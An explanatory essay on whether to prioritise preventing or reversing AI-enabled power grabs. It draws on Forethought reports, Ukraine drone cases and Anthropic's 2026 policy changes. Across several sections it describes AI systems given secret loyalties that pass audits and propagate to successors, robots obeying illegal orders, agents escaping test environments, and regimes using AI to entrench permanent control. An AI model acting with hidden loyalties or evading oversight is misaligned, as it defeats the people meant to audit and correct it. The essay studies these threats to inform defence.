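# Preventing AI-Enabled Power Grabs or Keeping Them Reversible: Which Should Come First?

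## What it means to prevent a power grab or to reverse one

An AI-enabled power grab is an illegitimate seizure of control over one or more states by a person or small group that relies on advanced AI. People plotting coups or gradual takeovers have always had to recruit soldiers, officials and technicians. AI could reduce the number of people they need by doing some of this work. A society can try to prevent such a seizure or keep the means to reverse one. It can do some of each but cannot fully do both, and people disagree about which should come first.

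This section uses a hypothetical case to define its terms. A country has replaced most of its riot police and its capital's garrison with autonomous robots that take orders from the head of government. The legislature refuses to extend a state of emergency. That night the head of government orders the robots to clear the chamber, declares the legislature dissolved and posts robots at the broadcaster, the central bank and the army's communications centre. Over the next months he arrests opposition leaders, appoints new judges and dismisses officials who are slow to carry out orders. Two years later AI systems do the dismissed officials' work, the engineers who could once shut the robots down have lost their access, and no party, army unit or foreign government can realistically remove him.

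The first night is the *seizure*, when the group takes control of the main levers of power. The arrests and dismissals belong to the *consolidation*, when the new ruler removes rivals and secures obedience while others could still remove him. *Entrenchment* is the phase when his removal has become very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

In real cases, a seizure of power can last for years and overlap with the consolidation, so opponents may not know which phase they are in. This can happen in an executive coup, in which a leader who already holds office wears down the courts and the legislature until no check remains. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the AI strategy institute Forethought, drew the usual distinction between this and a military coup, in which commanders take power abruptly and illegally, in an August 2025 podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*. His example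 of an executive coup is Venezuela, which was a democracy for decades and was widely regarded as authoritarian by 2020, though it is hard to name the day on which democracy ended.

Suppose the robots had needed a second approval, for instance from a senior judge, before they could deploy inside the capital. That rule would have applied on the first night, before the chamber was empty. It is a *preventive safeguard*, a measure meant to stop a seizure from being attempted or from succeeding. Now suppose instead that the order went through, but the engineers who maintain the robots and the officials who run taxes and payments stayed at home until the legislature sat again. Their refusal would have had its effect in the weeks that followed. It is part of the country's *reversal capacity*, which consists of the people, institutions, information and technical means that could undo a seizure after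 it has happened. The *reversal window* is the time they have to do this, between seizure and entrenchment. In the story, it closes as machines take over the strikers' jobs.

Non-cooperation of this sort has worked. Davidson cites a coup in Ghana whose leaders eventually handed power back to a more democratic government, because so many parts of society were discontented and the country could not function without them. He adds that sufficiently powerful AI might replace the people who refuse to cooperate, and much of the later argument depends on whether it could.

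Measures are classed as prevention or reversal by when they work, regardless of when they were set up. A strike by engineers, for example, is a means of reversal, but it is possible only if the state has kept human engineers in their jobs, their credentials still work, and they can reach one another over a network the ruler does not control. Nobody can arrange these conditions after the seizure, when the ruler controls the budget, hiring and probably the network. A country therefore has to prepare both kinds of measure before a seizure, and cannot leave reversal until later.

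### Three ways in which AI raises the risk

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out three risk factors in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and most later writing on the subject uses their terms.

*Singular loyalty* means AI systems openly built to obey one person or a small group. In their military example, a country under pressure from a rival replaces its soldiers with robots and trains the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which prevails when the two conflict. The robots will then carry out an illegal order in some circumstances. Nobody needs to have planned a coup when the robots were bought, because the head of state is commander-in-chief and can ask for obedient machines for ordinary reasons.

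Replacing soldiers with machines removes a check so familiar that constitutions hardly mention it. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes armies as networks that depend on obedience but leave each officer and soldier a little room to question an order, delay carrying it out or, in the extreme, refuse it if it is plainly unlawful. Because of that room, a corrupt order from the top is not automatically carried out at the bottom, as it would be if machines that always comply replaced the people. On Torges's account, the danger depends on how few points in the network control a decisive share of the force, and by default that number falls with every human who leaves the chain. The danger does not require full automation. In the AXRP interview, Davidson suggested that a tenth of the force might be enough, provided the other nine tenths were built to do nothing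 in a constitutional crisis.

A *secret loyalty* is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve one actor's interests. For example, a chief executive whose company has handed its research over to AI systems could instruct them to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation would do the same to its successors, and eventually an army would buy one of them. Forethought points out that a careful inspection at purchase could come too late, because compromised systems inside the company could by then have put great effort into passing it.

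*Exclusive access* means that only a few people can use the most capable AI systems. For example, a president and a handful of officials might keep the strongest hacking tools to themselves on security grounds and later use them against the army's own machines. Some inequality of access is already normal. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) note in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that the most advanced systems will exist first inside the companies that develop them, and expect competition to push companies towards keeping more of them in-house.

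The three factors reinforce one another. A workforce of openly obedient AI systems inside a company is the obvious tool for planting secret loyalties elsewhere, and a leader with exclusive access to a superior adviser can ask it how to get obedient robots into the army.

They also affect what happens after power is seized, so they matter to both sides of the dispute. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, and that it would find permanent loyalty much easier to secure from AI supporters. Secret loyalties could remain undiscovered in the AI systems an opposition would rely on. And if only the ruler's circle has the best AI, the people trying to remove him must plan, communicate and persuade with weaker systems.

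### What the scenarios require, and what exists in late 2026

Forethought's analysis concerns AI that surpasses top human experts in the skills that matter for taking power: weapons development, control of military systems, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. It also assumes robots that can fully replace soldiers and manual workers. A company that secretly designs and builds its own army needs nearly all of these capabilities, but a head of state with a loyal robot force needs far fewer. Davidson thinks such a leader could do without a brilliant AI strategist, because the strategy is obvious. The opening scenario is of this less demanding kind and depends mainly on machines that can do a soldier's or police officer's job.

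Those machines do not exist yet, but parts of them do, and most of the evidence comes from the war in Ukraine. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a Ukrainian attack drone, already in use with dozens of units, whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of the flight. Its maker stresses that the software is simple image recognition, very different from the large models that run in data centres. Both armies now use this sort of guidance routinely, according to Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, and Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful AI-guided strikes had risen tenfold since the start of the year. A human operator still usually picks the target.

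On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone with no radio link flew into Zaporizhzhia and chose its own target, most likely propane tanks of a type its software could recognise. It missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that the drone ran on an Nvidia minicomputer, which Nvidia does not sell in Russia but which is available on resale markets. Its retail price starts at 249 dollars. Autonomous targeting is therefore cheap and already in use, though this strike suggests it is also crude.

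Autonomous movement on the ground is further behind. In October 2026 a Ukrainian regiment reported that a supply robot had driven itself for 93% of a 20-kilometre route, with a human controlling it for the remaining 1.4 kilometres. UA.News' *A Ukrainian ground drone carried out its first combat mission* repeats the regiment's claim and adds that a laser scanner had mapped the route beforehand. None of the machines in these accounts can hold a building, arrest a judge or turn back a crowd without killing people, and the head of government in the scenario needs all three.

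Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, raises the same doubt from his experience as a company commander in the US military. Pilots fly most of the "AI-enabled" drones in service, he writes, and crews have to power them up or load them onto catapults. Most other equipment has no internet connection. Armies also change slowly. The US Defense Department, for example, used 8-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command system until 2019. Steckler is arguing against the idea that rogue AI could overthrow a government, and part of his argument does not apply to human plotters. A head of government does not need to hack or capture the military, because he commands it lawfully until he misuses it. But the slow pace of change would still constrain him, since he cannot stage an automated coup with an army that is still made up of people.

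Software has advanced faster than hardware. Steckler himself takes seriously the incidents of 2026 in which AI agents escaped their test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites. These incidents fall short of seizing an army's machines, but they make cyber offence the most advanced item on the list. Davidson recalled in 2025 two studies that placed AI systems near the top percentile of humans at persuasion, including an experiment on Reddit that its researchers were unlikely to publish. He expected strategic planning to lag because a political plan, unlike a computer program or a mathematical proof, gives no quick signal of success to train on.

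In a small proof of concept, Lamerton and Roger (2026, *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*) built a hidden loyalty into small research models. Outside audits mostly missed it, but checks of the training data caught it.

So far, replacing officials with AI is mostly an ambition. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) reports that the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents will take over half of federal government operations within two years, and that a Russian minister said AI could replace half of his country's officials. Gunitsky doubts that this would stop rulers from depending on people, since a small staff of engineers and data scientists must keep the systems running. He also describes a Chinese system, Zero Trust, that compared records across more than 150 state databases and flagged 8,700 officials suspected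 of stealing public money or favouring relatives. Local governments began to roll it back in 2019, under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. In the opening scenario, people like these are the ones who could reverse a power grab.

The seizure in that scenario is therefore not possible today. The obstacle is more physical than intellectual, and the two sides disagree about how long it will last.

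### Why the two aims compete

Effort is limited, so a country cannot build every safeguard and every means of recovery that people have proposed. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts a few dozen people at a handful of organisations who work on this risk, and fewer still who do so full time. An expert who spends a year on ways to detect hidden loyalties cannot spend that year working out how a dissolved legislature could keep meeting. The same trade-off applies to public money and philanthropic grants.

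Political capital is even scarcer, because the most important measures need the consent of the people they constrain. Torges observes that commanders welcome protection against hackers and forged orders, which secures their own control, but tend to resist any rule that requires a second party to approve the use of force. A reformer may persuade a sitting government to accept one such measure, but probably not several. Means of reversal can meet the same resistance, since few governments will want to fund a way to remove them from power.

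Rules are easiest to set before anyone knows whom they will hinder, and before armies and ministries depend on AI systems. Forethought holds that protections must be in place by the time AI can first give real help with a coup, and warns that the relevant abilities could arrive at about the same time. Stix and colleagues thought in April 2025 that it might soon be too late to regulate how companies use their own systems.

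There are three main positions on how to respond to this scarcity. The first is that prevention must come first, because AI could turn a seizure of power into a lock-in, an event after which far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely than before. The second is that it makes more sense to build the capacity to reverse a seizure, because the people whom safeguards are meant to bind can easily remove them. The third is to prioritize measures that serve both ends, and to choose between prevention and reversal only where no such measure exists.

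Much of the disagreement depends on three assumptions. The first is takeoff speed, or how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. A fast takeoff could cut the time available to reverse a power grab from years to weeks, and would leave less time to build safeguards. The second is whether outsiders would notice a power grab in time to stop it. The third is how many actors have comparable AI. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher if a single project leads the field, but still serious if several companies are level, because the executives or officials in charge of any one of them could attempt a power grab.

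## The case for putting prevention first

When a country fails to stop a power grab, it loses its freedom and many people suffer until the new ruler is removed. If he can never be removed, the country also loses every better government it might have had afterwards. People who would put prevention first believe that advanced AI makes this permanent loss much more likely than it has ever been, and their argument has five steps.

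1. Rulers have always needed soldiers to use force for them, officials to run the state and workers to produce what the state lives on.
2. Sufficiently capable AI and robots could do all of this work, and their makers could train them to obey the ruler.
3. Strikes, refusals and defections would then lose their force, because the ruler would no longer depend on the people who strike, refuse or defect.
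4. Slower causes that have ended or transformed regimes, such as a ruler's death, a change of successor or a gradual shift in what the ruling group believes, would also stop working, because AI systems need not die and their goals need not change.
5. A group that seizes power successfully may therefore keep it for as long as it wants, and nobody may ever undo the seizure.

If this is right, most means of reversal would fail when the country needed them, so scarce money, expertise and political capital should go first to stopping the seizure. The claim about refusal is the stronger part of the argument because it requires only machines good enough to replace people. It also matters from a regime's first years, whereas the claim about death and changing beliefs concerns centuries or longer and rests on more speculative technology.

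### How automation could end the power to refuse

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman distinguish two ways rebellions succeed. In the first, the regime's essential supporters, such as the army or the security forces, launch the coup or let it happen when they could have stopped it. Putting loyal machines in the essential posts would rule this out. In the second, the rebels win even though those supporters oppose them throughout, which would become implausible if the regime were strong enough relative to the population.

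Today, ordinary people can hurt a government by stopping work, for example at a tax office. They would lose that option once AI provides the essential services. Opponents would then have to do something active, such as sabotaging a power station or building a rival force, and a regime can watch for that. In 2022, renting eight high-end AI chips cost about 10 dollars an hour, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this much computing power probably matches or exceeds a human brain's. At that price, having one AI watch each citizen around the clock would have cost about 88,000 dollars per citizen per year, and there were only enough chips for a few million watchers. But the price of computation has historically fallen by a factor of 6 to 300 per decade, and a hundredfold fall would bring the yearly cost below 900 dollars per citizen. The three researchers also think a dominant regime would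 need much less surveillance than this.

The ruler's accomplices would be no safer than his subjects. Forethought's coups report warns that a leader who took power with human help could later replace even his closest allies with AI. Accomplices have often been best placed to stage the next coup, so replacing them would remove both a threat to the ruler and a restraint on him.

Two other changes, in how governments are funded and how fast they act, would weaken resistance before automation was complete. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous. Forethought compares this to the "resource curse", in which governments that live on oil or minerals tend to become less accountable because they do not need their citizens' taxes. Zershaaneh Qureshi quotes Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the coups report, as doubting that checks and balances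 which evolved over centuries at human speeds will carry over to AI speeds. For example, a court could do little about an AI workforce that did a year's administrative work in the three weeks the court needed to hear a case.

How far this argument applies depends on how much the regime has automated. Gunitsky's objection, that somebody has to keep the machines running, holds as long as AI cannot maintain itself. A regime might well automate its police years before its power stations, and the power-station engineers could still resist by refusing to work.

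### How a regime could outlast its founders

Regimes have also fallen for reasons unconnected with their own subjects. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman mention Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich", which foreign armies ended after 12 years, and the printing press, which helped Protestantism spread. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it possible to shut off nearly all such sources of change. The mechanism they describe is to store a set of values without error, build AI systems that faithfully carry them out, and prevent anyone or anything from disrupting those systems.

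Written texts store values poorly because nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of a technology they never saw. A stored AI system could apply the founders' values to new cases, since its makers could have discussed many edge cases with it. Digital storage also need not decay. If a machine keeps several copies of the data and uses the majority value for each digit, the chance of an error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. If, for illustration, damage affects any given digit in one copy out of a hundred, the majority is wrong about three times in 10,000 with three copies and about once in 100,000 with five. If the copies are in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action can destroy them all.

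Even if every digit of an AI system is stored perfectly, its goals could shift, because a system that acts in the world has to keep learning. The paper proposes giving little power to systems that have been running for a long time. A regime could frequently reset its AI systems to a tested state. For an important decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently and see whether they agree. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares this to Americans being able to summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them about the Constitution, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it. If some argument regularly destabilised the systems, the regime could keep them away from it, and in the extreme case it could halt philosophy and technological progress altogether.

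All of this assumes that the alignment problem, making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, can be solved. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think a regime seeking permanence would face a relatively simple version of it. The regime would need only human-level AI, and because it could ban rival systems, it could use slow and expensive inspection methods. If it still failed, they expect misaligned AI systems would end up ruling the world, which would not help the opposition much or restore ordinary politics.

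To show that a regime could prevent disruption, they assume an institution that already has uncontested military and economic power. It could use nuclear energy to survive a volcanic winter. It would have to stop other people from building weapons of mass destruction, building a rival of similar strength or escaping into space. They are most uncertain about cybersecurity, because a world with very centralised power might be vulnerable to a single global hack that a more decentralised world would survive.

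They consider the arguments about storage and disruption solid, but they are somewhat less certain of the argument about faithful execution because they cannot rule out every possible source of drift in the systems' goals. They are most confident about a civilisation that stays on Earth and accepts complete stagnation, which they think could remain stable for millions of years.

The paper argues that very stable institutions are feasible, but says little about whether anyone will build one. It explicitly does not claim that the long-term future necessarily depends on what people do now. Perhaps almost nobody would create an institution whose goals its own founders could not change, and perhaps most people would reach similar values after enough reflection. The paper also does not claim that stability would be available immediately after AGI, or that achieving it would necessarily take great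 effort.

Their claim about millions of years also requires a large majority of the world's economic and military powers to agree to set up the institution. A coup in one country falls far short of that. MacAskill partly addresses this by arguing that one country could lock in its own regime, and that this could last indefinitely if the country later dominated the world or kept a stable share of global power. Forethought's coups report adds that very rapid AI development could give the leading country such dominance. The claim of permanence is therefore strongest for a seizure in the United States or perhaps China, and much weaker for a state that a stronger neighbour could invade.

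The evidence on death and succession is mixed. The paper cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who considered succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. It also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg, then unpublished, which indicates that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if people did not age, because something other than aging usually removes dictators first. If Sandberg is right, the case for prevention depends much more on soldiers and officials being unable to defect than on rulers living indefinitely.

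### Lock-in escape velocity

A new ruler could extend his hold on power in stages, without securing even a century of it on the day he took over. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can make it very likely that they will stay in power for ten years. They use those years to find ways to make a further 20 very likely, and during those 20 they secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman had already observed that a regime could build up its stability gradually, develop the necessary technology along the way and decide only later which values to make permanent.

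MacAskill also explains why rulers would keep extending their hold on power. Power helps them protect whatever they value, and someone else always wants that power. Rapid technological change would bring new weapons and ideologies, and the surveillance used to guard against these would also protect the ruler. If medicine greatly lengthened human life, rulers would have much longer to enjoy their position.

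On this account, the point of no return could come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. MacAskill thinks a regime can probably already reach lock-in escape velocity, because AGI is likely to arrive within a few years or decades. A regime that still looks removable could therefore already be on course to stay in power permanently.

An invented example shows how much depends on the rate at which a regime becomes safer. Suppose that a regime has a 20% chance of losing power in its first period, and that this risk halves in each later period. The chance that it never falls is the product of its chances of surviving each period:

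0.8 × 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.65

The regime has about a 65% chance of lasting forever. But if its risk of falling stays at 20% in every period, its chance of surviving shrinks towards zero and it eventually falls. The table compares the two cases, using MacAskill's doubling periods of 10, 20 and 40 years.

| Period | Years since seizure at its end | Still in power if the risk halves each period | Still in power if the risk stays at 20% |
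|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 30 | 72% | 64% |
| 3 | 70 | 68% | 51% |
| 5 | 310 | 66% | 33% |
| 10 | 10,230 | 65% | 11% |
| No end | – | 65% | 0% |

A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its risk of falling drops fast enough that the risks in all the periods add up to a finite total. If the risk starts at 20% and halves each period, the total is 40%. If it instead drops to a half, a third and a quarter of the original 20%, and so on, the total grows without limit and the regime eventually falls, although it still has a 34% chance of surviving a hundred periods. Halving is more demanding when the periods also double in length, because the annual risk then has to drop to about a quarter of its previous level each time, from 2.2% to 0.5% to 0.1%.

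Nobody has measured such rates, and MacAskill gives none. But a regime can do irreparable harm without lasting forever. Although the regime in the constant-risk case is certain to fall eventually, it has a one in three chance of lasting 310 years, by which time everyone alive when it seized power would be dead.

### What a programme of prevention would contain

Forethought's report on coups sets out the most detailed prevention programme. It combines rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and steps to give several independent actors the power to intervene.

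The rules mainly address singular loyalty. AI systems should follow the law and refuse to help anyone break it, and government systems should not serve a party or an individual politician. No single person should control enough military AI to stage a coup. Large deployments could require approval from several senior officials, and perhaps a court could veto them. Alternatively, each officer could command only a small group of machines, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Forethought also suggests, more tentatively, that autonomous weapons should never operate against the country's own citizens, which would leave human soldiers to respond to any domestic insurrection. That rule would have barred the head of government in the opening scenario from using his robots to clear the legislature.

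AI companies would write some of these rules into their model specs, the documents that describe how an AI system should behave and guide its training. Other rules would go into contracts with governments, which a government cannot change on its own. Forethought admits that the rules are hard to draft. A rule to follow the law gives little guidance in a constitutional crisis, when each side claims that the law supports it. Overcautious rules would make AI less productive, which would give a power-seeking leader an excuse to drop them.

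Technical enforcement is the main defence against secret loyalty, and it also stops insiders from getting round the rules. Companies already train their models to refuse harmful requests and monitor how people use them, and Forethought would extend both practices to cover requests for help with coups. Reviewers would also study logs from many sessions, because a single session may reveal little. Some steps towards a coup look like ordinary lobbying, for example, and people search for software vulnerabilities to defend systems as well as to attack them.

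Auditors would look for hidden loyalties with access to the model's internals and training data, and ideally to the code that produced it. Lamerton and Roger's small experiment with a planted loyalty supports giving auditors access to training data. Security would have to withstand even the company's own senior executives. One simple measure is to take a digital fingerprint of the model straight after training and store copies in several places. If the model's fingerprint later changes, somebody has tampered with it, although this would not detect a loyalty inserted during training. A designated team would also try to insert a secret loyalty and obtain an unrestricted model under realistic conditions.

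Spreading power among several actors addresses the risk of exclusive access. Companies would report their systems' capabilities to employees, outside auditors, officials and legislators from all major parties. How widely they shared each capability would depend on how dangerous it was. Most people should have access to AI that is good at strategy. Hacking tools should go first to the people who secure critical systems. Military capabilities should stay restricted, but several government bodies should oversee them. Forethought also advises against merging all frontier AI development into one government project unless this is necessary to reduce other risks, because it might leave nobody outside the project with the expertise to audit it.

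Some measures address more than one risk. For example, an army that buys from several independent AI developers limits the damage one developer's secret loyalties could do and avoids depending on one person's goodwill.

Forethought believes that countermeasures could reduce the danger to very low levels if work on them begins now. It concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of them, but expects most potential plotters to be opportunists who would try only if they happened to gain the means. The countermeasures would then work partly by ensuring that few people ever get the chance.

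### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that lock-in may be feasible without being likely, and Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman make no strong claim about its likelihood. *Here Are The Pathways*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes AI-enabled coups as a convincing but newly formulated threat with little empirical work behind it. 80,000 Hours gives extreme power concentration its highest priority rating but says it is very uncertain about the scope of the problem and possible solutions.

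One reply is that rulers have often tried to make their beliefs and their power permanent, and failed because they lacked means that AI might supply. MacAskill cites the crusade that Pope Innocent III began in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. The crusade killed about 200,000 people, and the sect had vanished from Europe by 1350. Stalin and Pol Pot carried out purges with similar aims.

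Another reply is that a society with some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one over a long enough time. This is correct, but it adds little to the case against coups, because the stable state could just as well be a democracy that has made basic rights permanent.

The strongest reply is that if a permanent dictatorship would do a thousand times as much harm as a temporary one, it deserves equal attention even when it is only a thousandth as likely. This will persuade people who care about distant generations as much as their own, but those who discount the distant future, or distrust arguments that multiply very small probabilities by very large harms, will want better evidence that lock-in is likely.

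MacAskill accepts that a global dictator might later give up power or reflect at length on his values, and that the future would not be fully settled until then, but he doubts that this will happen. Moral progress often depends on open debate, and a dictator need never hear an opposing view. People who seize power are also more likely than average to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic.

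Public pressure might also disappear. MacAskill expects that most beings created after AGI will be AI systems whose preferences somebody has chosen, so rulers might design a future population that sincerely endorses their regime. An enlightened dictator is still possible, but the country's recovery would depend on one man's character, and later on that of any successor.

A more optimistic objection is that later and better AI could help restore the balance of power. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* replies that people could seize and entrench power with AI of intermediate ability, well before superintelligence exists. They would control the superintelligence when it arrived, and nobody else could use it to remove them. The paper also expects human power grabs to become possible earlier than a takeover by AI itself, because it would be easier for AI to seize power with the help of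 people who already held some.

The hardest objection for the prevention side is that a new regime may be weak. Just after the seizure, the ruler still needs many people, his AI systems may be unreliable, and the tools of permanent rule may not exist. In the invented example above, raising the regime's risk of falling in the first period from 20% to 50%, with every later risk unchanged, reduces the chance of permanent rule from 65% to 41%. Advocates of prevention answer that the ruler at first needs only enough security to survive while his AI workforce develops the tools of permanent rule.

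The strength of that answer depends on how quickly the ruler's machines can replace the country's engineers. If it takes weeks, the engineers will hardly have time to organise a strike, but if it takes five years, as it might with the robots of 2026, a strike can still bring him down in that time.

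## The case for investing in reversal

In the opening scenario, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens would have stopped the head of government only if it had still been in force when he gave the order. He had years to weaken it, because he chose the defence ministers, proposed the budget that paid for inspections and could declare an emergency. The case for reversal is that if a determined leader can remove or get round most safeguards before he acts, scarce effort is better spent on measures that could still force him from power afterwards.

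The case for investing in reversal does not seem to have a standard statement, as prevention has in Forethought's report on coups, so this section draws on people who were writing for other purposes. The claim that safeguards are fragile goes back to James Madison, and Forethought concedes part of it. The preference for recovery over prediction comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky and, for AI in general, from the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. None of them argues that reversal should come before prevention in dealing with AI-enabled power grabs.

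### Why safeguards may be gone when they are needed

The people who run the safeguards often have the most to gain from removing them. Forethought considers leaders of AI companies, heads of state and military officials the most likely to attempt a power grab. These people also approve a model's rules, decide whose orders a robot obeys and appoint the inspectors. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, and demands that they put his directives first and check only minimally whether they are legal. Officials resign and the press protests, but the courts, under pressure, let him go ahead. In another scenario, engineers at an AI company ask for ethical limits that go beyond the law, but managers persuade the company that these would harm productivity. The resulting AI workers will follow any legal instruction,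 which could later include one to plant secret loyalties.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the AI company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, addresses this problem but does not solve it. It recommends that once AI can automate the work of large research teams, developers should have controls that can restrain every insider, including the chief executive. This recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not commit to meeting it alone. Anthropic itself plans to log all critical development work and search the logs for worrying behaviour by staff and AI systems. The chief executive is also one of the two officers who propose changes to the policy, although the board must approve them.

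A defender also has to block every route to power, while a plotter needs only one. Forethought's rules cover five: badly designed command of military AI, secret loyalties, hacking of military systems, the secret build-up of a private force, and familiar kinds of coup or gradual takeover. If, for illustration, the safeguard on each route had a 90% chance of holding, independently of the others, the chance that all five held would be 0.9⁵, or about 59%, leaving a 41% chance that at least one route was open. A second independent safeguard on every route would cut this to about 5%, but a second safeguard adds little if it isn't independent, as when one leader appoints both inspectors. The calculation leaves out any route that nobody has thought of, but it also ignores the defender's advantage that a plotter who tries a blocked route may give himself away.

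Many steps towards a power grab are legal, at least when taken individually. Forethought imagines a head of state who moves all frontier AI development into a new government agency and gains sole use of its AI workforce. He wins elections by landslides with the AI's advice and chooses which opponents to take to court. He then stages a cyberattack on his own country's infrastructure, blames a foreign power and invokes emergency powers. Only the cyberattack is plainly a crime, so an AI system that scrupulously obeyed the law could have helped with most of the plan. Governments also hold many legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully, and cheap AI labour would remove that limit without any change in the law.

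Emergencies and competition then provide respectable reasons to drop whatever rules remain. An army that fears falling behind a rival will want its robots quickly, and will see a second approval before each deployment as something it can do without. *Locked Down*, an August 2026 essay by Leicht, describes a similar drift in American AI policy, where officials have begun to limit the strongest models to selected partners and to move decisions towards the intelligence agencies. Leicht thinks officials are reacting to real dangers, not plotting. They often partly reverse their measures, but some of the change usually stays, and each time control over AI ends up in fewer hands.

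### Parchment barriers

In *Federalist* No. 48, published in 1788, Madison argued that writing the limits of each branch of government into a constitution would not be enough to enforce them. He called such written limits "parchment barriers". He worried most about the legislature, which had been absorbing the powers of the other branches in several American states. His remedy, in No. 51, was to give the members of each branch both the means and a personal motive to resist the others.

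Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's Strategic Futures team, opened its blog with Madison's phrase in September 2026. He expects written limits on power to be weaker in future than they were in Madison's time because, as advocates of prevention also argue, machines may replace the people who could enforce a constitution by withdrawing their cooperation. Elections could then continue on schedule even though voters had no bargaining power left.

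Ball wants a balance of power in which no single actor or small group can dominate the rest. He does not conclude that countries should prepare to reverse a power grab. He also rejects the most radical decentralisation, because a world where any malicious individual could easily harm millions would be out of balance too. A balance of power serves both prevention and reversal, since strong rivals may deter a seizure or undo one. The parchment argument is therefore a good reason to move effort from written rules to counterweights, but it does not show whether those counterweights should be designed to work before a seizure or after it.

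### How hard safeguards are to remove

Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of the measures it recommends. It still recommends them, partly because one party acting alone cannot remove some of them, such as contracts with AI companies. Rules that require openness or divide up decisions also benefit other powerful people, who may join together to defend them. Forethought is partly right, but a government that cannot amend a contract may be able to end it and buy elsewhere. Contract terms will constrain the government only if every capable supplier insists on similar ones, or if legislators and courts can make the government keep them.

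Forethought also argues that anyone removing safeguards faces obstacles. If a security measure hardly slows researchers down, nobody can plausibly scrap it in the name of productivity. That is a good argument for designing safeguards that interfere little with work, but it lends little support to those meant to slow people down, such as requiring a judge's approval before robots enter the capital. Removal is also often visible, since engineers will notice when their company stops keeping logs. But this helps only if those engineers can find a newspaper that will print the story and a court or legislature that will act on it. A country would need much the same things to reverse a seizure of power.

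The claim that most plotters would be opportunists is more persuasive. Safeguards can be worth having even if they wouldn't stop a determined plotter, because many leaders who would use an easy chance to seize power would never spend years creating one. But leaders also drop safeguards for ordinary reasons such as war, cost or competition, and this may give an opportunist a chance to seize power without any planning. If Forethought is right about opportunists, losing safeguards for ordinary reasons matters nearly as much as sabotage.

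Its last hope is that even powerful leaders will support strong rules while nobody knows whom the rules will hinder. Such support may already be growing less likely, because the heads of the leading AI companies and of the American and Chinese governments can guess that the rules are most likely to hinder them.

The replies make a convincing case for safeguards against people who would not fight hard to remove them. But safeguards offer only delay and some warning against a leader who has decided to stay in office and has a few years to prepare.

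### Three tests from 2026

In 2026, limits on AI came under pressure in three cases, two involving sets of promises and one involving a contract dispute. None involved an attempted power grab, so they are evidence about how well such limits last, and only indirectly about coups.

Anthropic's first scaling policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing the development and deployment of its models if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Version 3.0, in force since 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic explained that if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic now promises to delay only under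 certain conditions. If it has clear evidence that it leads the field, it will delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes that it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at the frontier can show strong protections that it cannot yet match. Anthropic had revised the policy four more times by 8 July.

The old pledge was weaker than it looked. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, points to a footnote that already allowed the company to lower its protections if competitors did not meet similar standards. It adds that the new version lowers none of the protections in place. It also reports Anthropic's argument that the pledge gave the company a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but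 came to think that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company would not have kept.

Nine months later, at the end of November, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models anyway and moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the six-week delay as a precaution and not a response to a particular danger. Amodei (2026) wrote in the accompanying essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, that much depends on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Nobody had required Anthropic to do so in November. The company dropped the pledge when it judged the drawbacks too great and showed restraint when it saw fit, and no outsider could have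 compelled either decision. That fits the fragility argument, although it also shows that a developer can still show restraint after dropping the rule that required it.

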